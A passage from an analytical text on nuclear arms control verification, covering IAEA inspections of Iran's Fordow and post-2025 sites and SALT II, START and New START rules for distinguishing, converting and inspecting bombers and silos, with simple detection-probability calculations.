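Cascade halls need more frequent checks, but operators want to keep the design of their centrifuges secret. In the Hexapartite Safeguards Project of the 1980s, governments with an interest in centrifuge technology agreed on a compromise called limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors may enter the halls at short notice, which gives the operator little time to hide a change. The number of visits is limited, which restricts what inspectors can learn about the machines.

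### The undeclared change at Fordow

When Iran disclosed its Fordow plant in 2009, it acknowledged that it could later install better centrifuges there. By 2022 it was running two cascades of a newer model, the IR-6, with 166 machines each, alongside six cascades of the older IR-1. Iran had used both types to produce uranium enriched to up to 5 per cent and up to 20 per cent, although the JCPOA had ruled out enrichment at Fordow for 15 years.

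On 20 November 2022, Iran told the IAEA in an updated questionnaire that the two IR-6 cascades at Fordow, until then separate, would work together to enrich uranium from 5 per cent to 60 per cent. Inspectors visited two days later and found the cascades already running that way. The agency reminded Iran of its duty to give enough notice, and on 25 November it told Iran that it would inspect the plant more often and more intensively.

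Inspectors made unannounced visits on 16 and 21 January 2023. On the second visit, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring* report of 1 February 2023, they found the two cascades connected in a substantially different way from the one Iran had declared. Iran then said it had made the change on 16 January, after the inspectors left. The feed was still uranium enriched to 5 per cent, and the declared product was still enriched to 60 per cent. But the 60 per cent product now came from the other cascade, whose pipework Iran had modified to make the configuration easier to change.

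Two days after the discovery, the IAEA wrote to Iran that Iran had breached its duty to declare the change in advance. The practical objection was that inspectors had planned their measurements for one arrangement while the plant was running another. In *Non-Proliferation Treaty safeguards agreement with Iran* (2023), France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) were especially concerned that the switch came straight after an inspection. The timing is suspicious, but it does not prove that Iran meant to hide the change, and Iran left the new arrangement in place for inspectors to find.

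Inspectors got a more alarming result from a routine monthly check on 22 January. They wiped the point where the operator samples the product, and a laboratory found particles containing up to 83.7 per cent uranium-235. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring* report of 28 February 2023, Iran's explanation was that "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred when it started 60 per cent production in November or replaced a feed cylinder.

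The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2023), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, considered an accident unlikely. It suspected that Iran had experimented with higher enrichment without building up a stock.

On 26 February, inspectors sampled the cylinder that had collected all of Fordow's 60 per cent product since November and found the contents enriched to 60 per cent or below. This was good evidence that Iran had not put a large amount of more highly enriched uranium in that cylinder, but it could not settle the dispute about a brief experiment. For example, mixing a hypothetical 100 grams at 83.7 per cent into 19 kilograms at 60 per cent would raise the average by only about 0.12 percentage points.

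The agency therefore also compared Iran's operating data with its own measurements. On 30 March it told Iran that the data were "not inconsistent" with the explanation and that it had no further questions at that stage. It had found no sign that Iran had collected uranium enriched above 60 per cent at Fordow. These findings do not establish that the explanation was true, because the same data might also fit a short, deliberate test. The agency added that it could rule out diversion at the plant only after evaluating the annual stocktake. That evaluation was still under way at the end of May.

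Inspections at Fordow became much more frequent. Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster critical of the Iranian government, quoted Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, as promising a visit "almost every other day". Iran also gave the agency a corrected questionnaire. The first IAEA report on the case dates the submission to 25 January, and the later ones date it to 25 February. Iran may have submitted two versions, since the February one also covered plans for new cascades.

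In late April and early May, the agency installed one device at Fordow and another at a pilot plant in Natanz to monitor the enrichment level of the product. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) describes these as the first of their kind at the two plants and notes that technicians were still calibrating them at the end of May. Such a device addresses the problem at Fordow more directly than extra visits do, because it measures the product however the operator has connected the cascades.

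### How often inspectors need to come

The IAEA found the change at Fordow within five days and took this as evidence that it could detect changes in good time. A simple calculation shows how much that speed depended on frequent visits.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that visits come at random at an average rate of r per year, and that an alteration lasts for a time T, measured in years. On average rT visits fall within the alteration. If visits are independent of each other, the chance that none does is e^(−rT), so the chance of at least one is

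1 − e^(−rT).

With 12 visits a year and an alteration lasting a week, rT is 12 × 7/365, or about 0.23, and the chance is about 21 per cent. The table gives other cases, and its last row uses a visit rate close to the one Grossi announced for Fordow.

| Visits per year | One day | Five days | One week | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3% | 15% | 21% | 63% |
| 52 | 13% | 51% | 63% | 99% |
| 182 | 39% | 92% | 97% | over 99% |

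Inspectors would need about 156 visits a year, or three a week, to have a 95 per cent chance of catching an alteration that lasts a week. That is feasible at a single plant of wide concern, but would be very expensive across an industry.

The formula assumes that the operator cannot predict the visits. If inspectors always came on the first of the month, an operator could fit a week's alteration between two visits. When visits are truly random, an operator gains nothing by starting just after the inspectors leave, because they are as likely to return the next day as on any other day. Real visits are never quite this random, because inspectors have to work around holidays, budgets and travel arrangements. An operator who notices that they seldom come twice in one week can reduce the risk of being caught by starting just after a visit.

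The calculation also assumes that inspectors notice the alteration on any visit made while it is in place. If they notice it only with probability p, the chance of detection falls to 1 − e^(−prT). At 12 visits a year and p = 0.5, the chance for a 30-day alteration drops from 63 to 39 per cent. An operator might also reverse a small change before the inspectors reach the hall. At Fordow the IAEA can start an unannounced inspection within two hours of notifying Iran, so an operator there would have to reverse the change very quickly.

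But the formula is too pessimistic for enrichment, because it treats an alteration as undetectable once it is over. Particles can stay on surfaces long after an operator has returned the plant to its declared state, so a late visit may still find them. By Iran's account, the fluctuation that produced the particles enriched to 83.7 per cent may have happened in November, two months before inspectors collected them.

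Cameras change the result because they record between visits. If a camera captures an alteration with probability c, independently of the visits, the chance of detecting it becomes

1 − (1 − c)e^(−rT).

With 12 visits a year, a camera with c = 0.9 raises the chance of detecting a week-long alteration from 21 to 92 per cent. The value of c depends on whether the camera points at the right place, keeps working and shows a change that somebody can recognise. An enrichment monitor is useful because a change in the product might not be visible on camera.

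Inspectors also have to get the recording and watch it, or the camera adds nothing. If they collect it in person on 12 random visits a year, they will wait a month on average to see it. Such a camera makes detection much more likely, but not necessarily quick.

### Cameras without recordings

Iran had already put the IAEA in that position. Under the JCPOA, the agency monitored Iran's centrifuge workshops, its heavy water and the uranium ore concentrate from its mills until February 2021. Iran then stopped implementing the agreement, but let the cameras keep running on condition that the recordings stayed in storage. The agency was meant to recover the missing record later if diplomats revived the deal.

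In June 2022 Iran asked the agency to take the equipment out. Inspectors removed 27 cameras, an enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow monitor at the heavy-water plant, and left them in Iran under seal. For nearly a year, nothing recorded how many centrifuge parts Iran's workshops were making.

For the first of these periods, the IAEA could in principle check that the stored recordings were genuine and complete, and compare them with Iran's declarations. For the second, it would have only Iran's own records and whatever else inspectors could find. The agency concluded in 2023 that it could not restore continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, heavy water or ore concentrate, even if Iran returned to full compliance. It would have to establish a new baseline with a fresh count, and could not rule out that Iran had made many more centrifuges in the meantime.

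In May 2023 the agency installed cameras again at workshops in Isfahan that made rotor tubes and bellows, two of the main parts of a centrifuge. The cameras could help it count parts made from then on but not those already in store, so it also asked Iran to help establish the existing stock. It still needed access to the recordings too.

### Iran after June 2025

Inspectors kept their access to the enrichment plants themselves until June 2025, and were carrying out near-daily inspections in Iran. On 13 June Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities, and the IAEA stopped its inspections. The United States struck three of the facilities on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

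In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspectors to return. Inspectors went back to some undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power station and a research reactor in Tehran, and in November IAEA (2025) reported that they had carried out DIVs as well as inspections. But Iran kept them away from the bombed sites. *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, an Associated Press story carried by Castanet, reported the agency's warning that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the nuclear material at those sites. The agency demanded a special report on the location and condition of the material, which Iran's safeguards agreement requires after events of this kind. On 20 November the IAEA's Board passed a resolution on Iran, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day.

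The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), issued on 4 June, reports that inspectors estimated Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium when the strikes began on 13 June 2025. This included 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent, which Grossi has said could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to make them. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of the 60 per cent uranium, and had estimated those 8 kilograms from operating records.

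After June 2025 the agency could monitor the material only from outside the sites. In February 2026 it reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. Satellite pictures could not show whether the vehicles were moving uranium, clearing debris or doing something else. The agency asked to check the tunnels and their contents, but Iran refused, citing the attacks.

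Isfahan also has a declared enrichment plant that the IAEA has never seen. Inspectors cancelled their first design check there when the war began, and they do not know exactly where the plant is. Iran has told them that the plant was attacked too. The IAEA cannot confirm that, or tell whether the plant contained nuclear material.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. According to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of the IAEA's 13 November report published on an Iranian news site, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June. They planned a final agreement that would deal with the enriched uranium, partly by diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision. Three weeks later, Donald Trump declared the memorandum over. In September, the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council.

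By the November report, inspectors had access only to Bushehr, where they checked the fuel and the design information in September and October. They kept notifying Iran of planned inspections and DIVs elsewhere, but Iran did not admit them to any of those sites. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026) reports that the agency could not rule out a diversion. The agency lacked the evidence to do so, and it did not claim to have found one.

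Iran mainly argues that it cannot admit inspectors while the United States threatens further attacks. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) notes that military action had twice followed IAEA findings within 18 months, and that the US State Department was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. That sequence does not show that inspectors' findings guided the attacks, but an inspector who locates the uranium produces the information an attacker would want, so Iran faces a version of the problem that Coe and Vaynman found in Iraq. Grossi promised to protect confidential information and suggested gradual steps towards a return. He maintains that Iran cannot legally suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

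### What inspectors could recover after the gap

The uranium inventory is the easiest part of the record to rebuild, because the material cannot disappear and inspectors know roughly how much there was. If Iran let them in, they could weigh and sample every container and compare the total with the figures for 13 June 2025. Finding all 440.9 kilograms in the original containers would resolve much of the uncertainty about the stockpile. Inspectors would still have to check whether Iran had enriched more uranium during the gap, because new material could have replaced any it had removed.

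A shortfall would be harder to interpret because some uranium may lie under collapsed buildings or have leaked during the attacks, and a state that had hidden some could give the same explanation. Inspectors would also have to rule out more undeclared movements and processing the longer the gap in inspections lasts.

Even when inspectors have access, such questions can take a long time to resolve. In March 2022, inspectors watched Iran dissolve scrap and metal declared to contain 302.7 kilograms of natural uranium, and their measurements did not match that figure. Nearly a year later, Iran accepted that there was a shortfall, and in April 2023 it sent revised accounts. The IAEA rejected them because Iran had not based the new figures on proper measurements, and corrected accounts are useful only if inspectors can compare them with something physical.

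Inspectors can also repeat the design checks at plants that survived. They would trace the pipes again, update the essential equipment list and establish how the operator now runs the plant. This would give them a sound description of the present configuration, but they could learn about earlier configurations only from evidence such as particles, operating records or accounts from people willing to talk. At the Isfahan enrichment plant they have no earlier check to compare with, so they would have to treat even an intact building as new.

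Centrifuges are the hardest part to verify. For nuclear material, an equation with a known opening stock limits how much can be missing, but there is no such equation for centrifuges. The IAEA has been unable to verify Iran's centrifuge production since February 2021, and reported in June 2026 that it could give no information on the current inventory. Inspectors could count the machines Iran showed them, and use factory records and purchases of materials to estimate how many others it might have made. They might also recover the recordings from 2021 and 2022, if they survive. The agency left the recording equipment sealed at the sites where it had been working, including Natanz, which Israel and the United States have since bombed.

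## Making limited and unlimited weapons look different

IAEA inspectors can usually enter a declared plant and follow its pipes, but the negotiators of the SALT II treaty had to write rules that each side could check from orbit, without inspectors. This was hard because some of the weapons they wanted to limit looked much like others they wanted to leave alone. For example, the Soviet Union used some of its bombers as tankers, and the United States planned to put long-range cruise missiles on some B-52s but not on others.

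### Why one test counts for a whole type

The negotiators relied mainly on SALT II's type rule, under which a single ICBM test from one launcher made every launcher of that type count toward the treaty's limits. The rule suits observers who depend on satellites, because a test launch is hard to hide.

The SALT II treaty applied the same reasoning to aircraft and their weapons. If a party flew a cruise missile more than 600 kilometres in a test, all cruise missiles of that type counted as long-range. The treaty also capped the average number of these missiles per cruise-missile bomber at 28. For this purpose, each bomber was assigned the largest load that any bomber of its type could carry on one mission.

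SALT II deliberately overcounted by placing every ICBM launcher in two Soviet areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, under the limit for missiles with several independently aimed warheads, whatever missile each launcher held. The parties also agreed that any launcher they built or converted in future would show on the outside whether it was for missiles of that kind. But they exempted programmes already under way in 1979, so older silos could still look alike.

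Under a type rule, an observer does not have to prove anything about an individual aircraft or silo. Every one of that type counts unless the owner shows why it should not, which is a heavy burden for an owner who uses only part of a fleet for the limited role.

### Two ways to exempt an aircraft

SALT II named four existing types of heavy bomber: the American B-52 and B-1, and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev. Every aircraft of these types counted as a heavy bomber unless it had functionally related observable differences (FRODs) indicating that it could not perform a heavy bomber's mission. The other side had to be able to verify these differences by national technical means, although the owner could take cooperative measures to help.

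The treaty also treated bombers with long-range cruise missiles more strictly than other heavy bombers, through a series of nested limits. Leaving aside air-launched ballistic missiles, they were:

- 2,250 launchers and heavy bombers of all kinds, from 1981;
- within that total, 1,320 launchers of multiple-warhead missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles;
- within the 1,320, no more than 1,200 launchers of multiple-warhead missiles.

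A party with all 1,200 permitted missile launchers could therefore have 120 cruise-missile bombers. It would have to give up one launcher for each additional bomber of that kind.

A party with a new type of bomber could exclude some of the aircraft from the 1,320 limit only if they had functionally related observable differences (FRODs) indicating that they could not do the job of a cruise-missile carrier. The test was easier for the four existing types, because aircraft without cruise missiles needed only "externally observable differences" from those that had them.

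The treaty contains no explanation for its two standards, but the size of the exemption may be part of the reason. A tanker that passed the stricter test was exempt from all the limits on heavy bombers, while a B-52 that passed the easier one still counted towards the limit of 2,250. This cannot be the whole explanation, because new types had to pass the stricter test to get the same partial exemption as the B-52.

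The age of the aircraft probably mattered too. Designers of a new bomber can give its two versions different structures from the start, while the owner of an existing fleet would have to rebuild it. Much of the relevant equipment is also out of sight. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions, warned in *Verification Technologies* (1990) that satellites may not readily see the hardware that determines whether a bomber can carry cruise missiles. An honest owner of existing bombers might therefore have been unable to pass the stricter test.

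SALT II let each party equip up to 16 aeroplanes to test long-range cruise missiles or air-launched ballistic missiles without counting them towards the treaty's limits. These aeroplanes needed FRODs to distinguish them from others of the same type that could not do the job, so here the FRODs marked the aircraft that had the capability instead of those that lacked it. Without them, if a party had tested missiles from a converted transport, the other side might have suspected every transport of that model.

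### How the rules applied to real aircraft

SALT II gave the Soviet Union six months from the treaty's entry into force to add FRODs to the 31 Myasishchev aircraft it used as tankers. The negotiators evidently did not consider this use sufficient proof.

The treaty required a visible feature related to the aircraft's function but did not specify the feature. A fuel hose would have shown that the aircraft could refuel others, but an aircraft with a hose might still be able to drop bombs. A permanently closed bomb bay would have been better evidence, because a bomber that carries its weapons inside has to open the bay to release them. The test was demanding on paper, but nobody learned how well it would work under the treaty, because SALT II never entered into force and the six months never began.

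START dealt with the same aircraft 12 years later. Its negotiators agreed to treat all but three of them as "former heavy bombers", a separate class for unarmed tankers, reconnaissance aircraft and jamming aircraft. The Soviet Union had converted the other three to carry oversized cargo for its space shuttle.

SALT II did not require the Tupolev-142, a Soviet aircraft for hunting submarines, to have any distinguishing feature. The treaty declared that these aircraft, "in their current configuration", were a different type from the Tupolev-95 bomber. But a later American commentary on START, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, describes the design of the two aircraft as essentially identical. The exemption therefore depended on the aircraft's name and declared job, which could not show whether it was able to carry nuclear weapons.

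The negotiators limited the exception to the Tupolev-142's existing configuration, allowed the Soviet Union to improve the aircraft only as an anti-submarine system, and agreed that the exception set no precedent. START later generally exempted maritime aircraft, but not those with essentially the same design as a counted bomber. This ruled out the Tupolev-142, so the negotiators exempted it by name again. The exemption was a political bargain, and the United States could not have confirmed its basis by looking at the aircraft.

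The American B-52G is the best-documented case of the easier test. *Opportunities to Reduce the Cost of Some B-52 Modifications* (1982), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, describes the Air Force's October 1981 plan to equip 105 B-52Gs with cruise missiles and leave another 67 without them. The Air Force eventually equipped 98.

Without a visible difference, converting the first B-52G would have made all 172 count as cruise-missile carriers. The Air Force also planned to convert 96 of the newer B-52Hs, which would have brought the total to 268. With strakelets to distinguish the converted B-52Gs, the total was 201. If the treaty's limits had applied to that fleet, the strakelets would have kept 67 aircraft from counting toward the 1,320 limit.

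The strakelets were mainly a label, but on the B-52G they also had some connection to function. They housed larger air inlets, which supplied more cooling air to the aircraft's systems, including those that supported the cruise missiles.

However, the connection was weak evidence about the 67 aircraft without strakelets, which were the ones a Soviet analyst would have worried about. The Air Force could have left the part off a missile carrier, perhaps with some loss of cooling. SALT II allowed up to 20 long-range cruise missiles on a B-52, so 67 falsely labelled aircraft could have hidden at most 1,340 missiles.

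### What START changed

START gave each side the right to inspect the other's bombers, a right that SALT II had not provided. It also made it more important to classify them correctly. Under the draft rules that OTA described in 1990, each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles would count as ten warheads, and a nuclear bomber without them as one. Passing off 50 of these cruise-missile bombers as ordinary nuclear bombers would hide 450 warheads, or 7.5 per cent of the 6,000 that the treaty was to allow.

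The treaty sorted heavy bombers into five categories:

- those with long-range nuclear cruise missiles;
- those with other nuclear weapons only;
- those with non-nuclear weapons only;
- test aircraft;
- training aircraft.

The parties listed their air bases by the category of bomber at each. OTA had suggested that basing different kinds of bomber at different places could make monitoring easier. If a base has only one declared category, an inspector does not have to tell similar aircraft apart, and a missile carrier parked among ordinary bombers would need an explanation.

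START required certain weapons to be "distinguishable", meaning that they differed in the totality of their functional and external features. The other side would judge this by national technical means or, if it found those observations inconclusive, during an inspection. The United States understood the rule to require a functional difference in every case, according to its *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*. If that difference was inside the aircraft, the owner also had to provide an external one. Inspectors had to be able to see the external difference, but the owner did not have to ensure that satellites could detect it or display the aircraft to them.

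| Test | Must the difference relate to function? | How does the other side see it? |
|---|---|---|
| SALT II: functionally related observable difference | Yes, and it must indicate whether the aircraft can do the job | By national technical means |
| SALT II: externally observable difference | No | From the outside, with no right of inspection |
| START: distinguishable | Yes, with an external difference added if the functional one is hidden | By national technical means or, if these are inconclusive, during an inspection |

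START could require a functional difference for every bomber because inspectors could check things that a satellite would miss. It therefore did not need an easier test for existing aircraft, like the one used for the B-52G.

According to START's *Agreed Statements*, each party chose the distinguishing features of its own bombers. A party that thought the other's features insufficient could raise the matter in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the treaty's forum for disputes. The American commentary adds that the bombers' owner had an implicit duty to choose meaningful features. This arrangement lets engineers choose features that suit their aircraft, but a complaint may come after the owner has paid for the modification.

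At a technical exhibition, the owner presented an example of an aircraft and demonstrated its distinguishing features before the other side had to rely on them. Inspectors at an air base could then compare the bombers there with the one exhibited. The exhibition gave inspectors a baseline, much as the first design check does at a nuclear plant. It could not establish that every other aircraft matched, so later inspections were meant to check that.

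The United States kept its old B-52C, D, E and F bombers in long-term storage at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona. They were generally unsafe to inspect in detail, so the parties agreed to skip the exhibitions and require that these aircraft stay at the base until the United States eliminated them. Inspectors could count the aircraft and look at them as they stood. In effect, the location replaced the distinguishing feature, since seeing one elsewhere would have been evidence of a violation.

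START kept the stricter satellite requirement for some equipment. Mobile missile launchers built for training, which could not launch anything, had to differ from real launchers in ways that national technical means could detect. The same applied to any mobile launchers for space rockets the parties might develop. The negotiators may still have wanted a difference that a satellite could see because a mobile launcher can be away from its base when inspectors arrive.

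START also kept the type rule. It classed the Peacekeeper as a missile for mobile launchers, even though the United States deployed it only in silos, so spare Peacekeepers counted towards a limit of 250 on undeployed missiles for mobile launchers. If one bomber had a range above 8,000 kilometres, or had long-range nuclear cruise missiles, its whole type generally counted as heavy bombers.

A satellite cannot measure an aircraft's range, so the negotiators added a size test. If a bomber's outline, seen from directly overhead, covered more than 310 square metres, its type counted as heavy unless the owner satisfied the other side that it met neither condition for a heavy bomber. They chose the figure to catch new bombers about as large as the Soviet Backfire. Size is only a rough guide to range, but anyone can measure it from a good photograph. The owner, who knows the aircraft's real range,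 has to supply the missing evidence.

New START relied less on visible features to tell weapons apart. It set a combined limit of 800 on launchers and heavy bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. Every nuclear bomber counted as one warhead, so whether it carried cruise missiles no longer affected the total, which removed one way to cheat. Inspectors still had to distinguish nuclear bombers from those that carried only conventional weapons.

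### Choosing a feature

These cases suggest that the best distinguishing feature is something the weapon needs to do its job. A cruise-missile bomber, for example, needs attachment points for the missiles, connections to control them, and accurate navigation so that they start from a known position. Removing any of these would be better evidence than adding a label, provided the owner cannot easily put it back.

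The Air Force's plans for the B-52G show why an owner may resist making limited and unlimited weapons look different. The Air Force was fitting new navigation and computing equipment to all its B-52Gs and B-52Hs, with duplicate units so that cruise missiles could still be launched if the main units failed. GAO pointed out that the 67 B-52Gs without cruise missiles did not need all the duplicates, and that omitting the surplus units would save $21.6 million.

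Air Force officials replied that two versions would require a major software revision, more flight tests, and extra spending on support and training. GAO found these objections reasonable but noted that the Air Force had not done the analysis to support them. Though unrelated to verification, the proposal would have created a functional difference between the two groups of aircraft. Equipping them identically, as the Air Force preferred, would have brought the 67 exempt bombers closer to being cruise-missile carriers.

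That difference would also have been inside the aircraft, where no satellite could see it. Satellites may have been able to detect missiles hanging outside an aircraft. Colonel General Alexander Maksimov claimed in a Soviet military newspaper in 1989 that they could make out details of 20 to 30 centimetres and determine whether an American B-1 bomber "is equipped with missiles". But satellite images would not show whether an empty bomber had the right computers and wiring, and a crew could load the missiles after the satellite had passed. SALT II banned deliberate concealment, but it did not require the parties to change their existing construction, conversion or overhaul practices.

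A feature that the other side can see may still be easy to fake. Suppose an observer thinks there is a probability p that a party has secretly equipped its exempt aircraft. An honest party always shows the agreed feature, and a cheating party can produce the same appearance with probability q. After seeing the feature, the observer should put the probability of cheating at

pq / (pq + 1 − p).

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 10 per cent. If the agreed feature is a plain wing, a cheat can leave off the strakelets, so q is 1 and the probability stays at 10 per cent. If the feature is a closed bomb bay, and a cheat has only a one in ten chance of making a usable bay look permanently closed, the probability falls to about 1 per cent.

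A label can still be useful when the observer has other sources. Once the United States had declared that all its cruise missile carriers had strakelets, a photograph of a B-52G with cruise missiles under its wings but no strakelets would show a violation. Without that declaration, the photograph would be ambiguous. To keep up the deception, a cheat would also have to hide the loading, the training and the missile stores. OTA argues more generally that each declaration gives a cheat another false story to keep consistent.

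The cost to an honest party also depends on what the feature is meant to prove. The Air Force planned to spend $35 million on strakelets for its 96 B-52Hs, or about $365,000 each. GAO doubted the need for them, because the B-52H did not need the extra cooling and already had visibly larger engines, which Soviet officials had recognised as a difference during the talks. GAO suggested that a special marking might be enough, if the aircraft needed any marking at all. This is sensible for a feature that serves only as a label, because an expensive fairing is no harder to leave off than a painted stripe.

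It also matters which aircraft receive the mark. Fitting strakelets to the carriers was convenient because those aircraft were going into the workshop for their missile equipment anyway, whereas marking the exempt aircraft would have meant modifying every other B-52 before the first carrier appeared. But because unmarked aircraft were exempt, a cheat could disguise a carrier by leaving the strakelets off. If the exempt aircraft carry the mark, all unmarked aircraft count toward the limit, and a cheat has to imitate a feature that the negotiators can make difficult to copy.

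## Converting bombers and launchers, and undoing the conversion

SALT II's negotiators mostly had to distinguish between weapons that already had different roles. Later treaties also covered weapons whose roles governments wanted to change. A government with more nuclear bombers than a treaty allows can scrap the extra ones or convert them, which means altering them so that they no longer count toward the limit.

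Converting a bomber lets its owner keep using it in a conventional war, but gives the other side less certainty than scrapping it would. Under New START, a party could eliminate a bomber by cutting off a wing or the tail, or by cutting the fuselage in two, at a place that was obviously not an assembly joint. It then left the pieces where satellites could see them for 60 days. A converted bomber remains intact, so the main question is how quickly its owner could undo the conversion.

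### How a weapon left the count

The US government explained New START's rules to the Senate in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. A converted launcher had to be incapable of launching a long-range missile, and a converted bomber incapable of using nuclear weapons. The other party also had to be able to confirm the result. The procedure had five steps:

1. The owner chose a method, either from a list in the treaty's protocol or one of its own.
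2. It notified the other party at least 30 days before starting, and again within five days of starting and of finishing. The second notice named the method.
3. It exhibited the first converted item of each type, to show how the work was done and how to recognise the result.
4. It made each converted bomber or submarine available for inspection for 30 days. A bomber could not fly during that time, and a submarine had to be at its base.
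5. Once the conversion was complete and confirmed, the item left the count.

If an owner devised its own method, the other party could raise questions in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's forum for disputes, and ask for a demonstration. But the owner could use the method without waiting for the other party's agreement.

The rules also set no minimum cost for reversing a conversion. Under the American commentary, weapons damaged in accidents counted as eliminated if repairing them would be too expensive to be practical. The commentary has no similar test for converted bombers, so a bomber could pass even if making it nuclear-capable again would be fairly cheap.

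### Concrete for the heaviest missiles

START II, which never took effect, was much stricter about the SS-18, a very large Russian ICBM that counted as ten warheads. The first START treaty would have left 154 silos for it. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *START II Treaty* (1995), American negotiators conceded in December 1992 that Russia could reuse 90 of these silos for single-warhead missiles. In return, Russia agreed to destroy every SS-18 and to convert the 90 silos in a way that would be hard to reverse. If Russia had later put SS-18s back into all 90 silos, it would have gained 810 warheads.

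According to the U.S. Senate's *START II Article-by-Article Analysis* (1993), Russia was to pour concrete into the base of each silo to a height of five metres, making it too shallow for an SS-18. Russia was also to fit a ring near the top, no more than 2.9 metres across and too narrow for an SS-18 to pass through. Nobody could remove the ring without destroying it and its attachment to the wall. The replacement missile, the SS-25, would sit in a canister no more than 2.5 metres wide.

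The silo was wider than the ring, so five metres of concrete would have a volume of at least 33 cubic metres and weigh about 80 tonnes.

A team of up to ten American inspectors could check the work either by watching the whole pour from a place with a clear view into the silo or by measuring the silo's depth before and after. To do the latter, they would measure from the lower edge of the closed door to the floor before the pour, and to the top of the concrete after it had hardened. The two measurements should differ by five metres.

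Alternatively, they could stay away during the pour and take only the two measurements. Russia suggested this to save money. But the measurements show where the new floor is, not what lies under it, so a thin slab over an empty space would give the same reading as solid concrete. The United States was interested only if someone could find equipment to check that the concrete was sound.

After the conversion, the United States could make four extra visits a year to converted silos to check that the missile had one warhead and that the ring was still there. At that rate, inspectors would need more than 22 years to see all 90. Such visits would be far too infrequent to catch a change that takes a day, but they may be enough when reversing the conversion means cutting out a ring and breaking up 80 tonnes of concrete. Russia would also have needed new SS-18s, because it was to cut up all the existing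 missiles or use them as space rockets. The American analysis judged that the silo work alone would be "extremely difficult and time-consuming to reverse", but inspectors never had the chance to test that judgement.

START II took almost the opposite approach, letting each party "reorient" up to 100 heavy bombers to conventional missions without physically converting them. The party had to keep these aircraft at separate bases, at least 100 kilometres from stores of nuclear bomber weapons, and could not train their crews for nuclear missions. If it reoriented only part of a fleet, those aircraft needed a difference visible to satellites, but this difference did not have to affect what they could do.

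The United States wanted this arrangement for its B-1 bombers, which it planned to move to a conventional role, but it needed the option of returning them to a nuclear one if it retired the B-52H. The treaty let an owner make that return once, after 90 days' notice, and the aircraft could not then switch back to a conventional role. In exchange for this flexibility, reoriented bombers left START II's warhead count but stayed in the first START treaty's count. The 90-day warning depended on a treaty rule rather than on physical changes to the aircraft, so an owner willing to cheat could return an unaltered bomber to a nuclear role without notice.

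### Taking the nuclear parts out of bombers

The United States eventually took the B-1 out of its nuclear role by physically converting it. *START Compliance* (Liang, 2011) quotes a Pentagon official as saying that the United States had exhibited a converted B-1B to Russia a few weeks earlier.

The B-1B had mounting points, called hardpoints, for carrying nuclear cruise missiles under its body. Joe Stupic, head of the Air Force's B-1 division, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the structure that holds a pylon, the bracket between aircraft and weapon, is still there, but the wiring, power supply and cruise missile control box are gone. "It was all ripped out for the START Treaty", he said, and restoring it would take a lot of work.

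The United States planned to convert every B-1B, which made cheating harder. Once it had done so, it would have no nuclear B-1Bs among which to hide a restored aircraft, and no legitimate reason to train crews or keep spare parts for them. Russia could then visit one of the two B-1B bases each year and choose up to three aircraft to inspect.

B-52Hs were harder to convert because the United States wanted to keep some of them nuclear. When Liang wrote in May 2011, the Pentagon had not yet chosen a method. General Robert Kehler, who commanded US nuclear forces, wanted a bomber that clearly could not deliver nuclear weapons but could still use every conventional weapon, including precision-guided ones. The Air Force therefore could not close the bomb bay or cut off the attachments under the wings, and could remove only parts with a specifically nuclear purpose.

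The Air Force converted its first B-52H at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana in 2015. The best public description comes from a Russian letter of complaint in 2018. The *Wall Street Journal* published the letter, and TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* quotes it. Technicians removed an interconnection box and the switch that enables the nuclear codes. They blocked the switch's position with a plate, removed cable connectors and capped the bundles of wire. Judging by the letter, most of the wiring stayed in the aircraft.

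All of these changes were internal, so the aircraft also needed an external difference. Before the work began, Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson told Air & Space Forces Magazine that each modified aircraft would have a box visible from outside. TWZ instead describes a pair of prominent antennas on the rear fuselage of aircraft that can still carry nuclear weapons. As with the strakelets, a state that wanted to cheat could leave the antennas off a nuclear-capable aircraft.

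New START generally banned nuclear and conventional bombers from sharing a base, with an exception that the United States planned to use for the B-52H. Inspectors visiting a shared base could therefore choose up to two of the converted aircraft and check that they still could not use nuclear weapons.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a base has 20 converted bombers and the owner has secretly restored five. The chance that two randomly chosen aircraft are both still converted is

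(15/20) × (14/19) ≈ 0.55,

so the inspectors have about a 45 per cent chance of finding a restored one. Three such visits would raise it to about 83 per cent. If the owner had restored only one aircraft, a single visit would have a 10 per cent chance. The inspections were therefore better at catching a large reconversion than a small one, provided the inspectors could recognise a restored aircraft when they saw it.

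### Closing four tubes on each submarine

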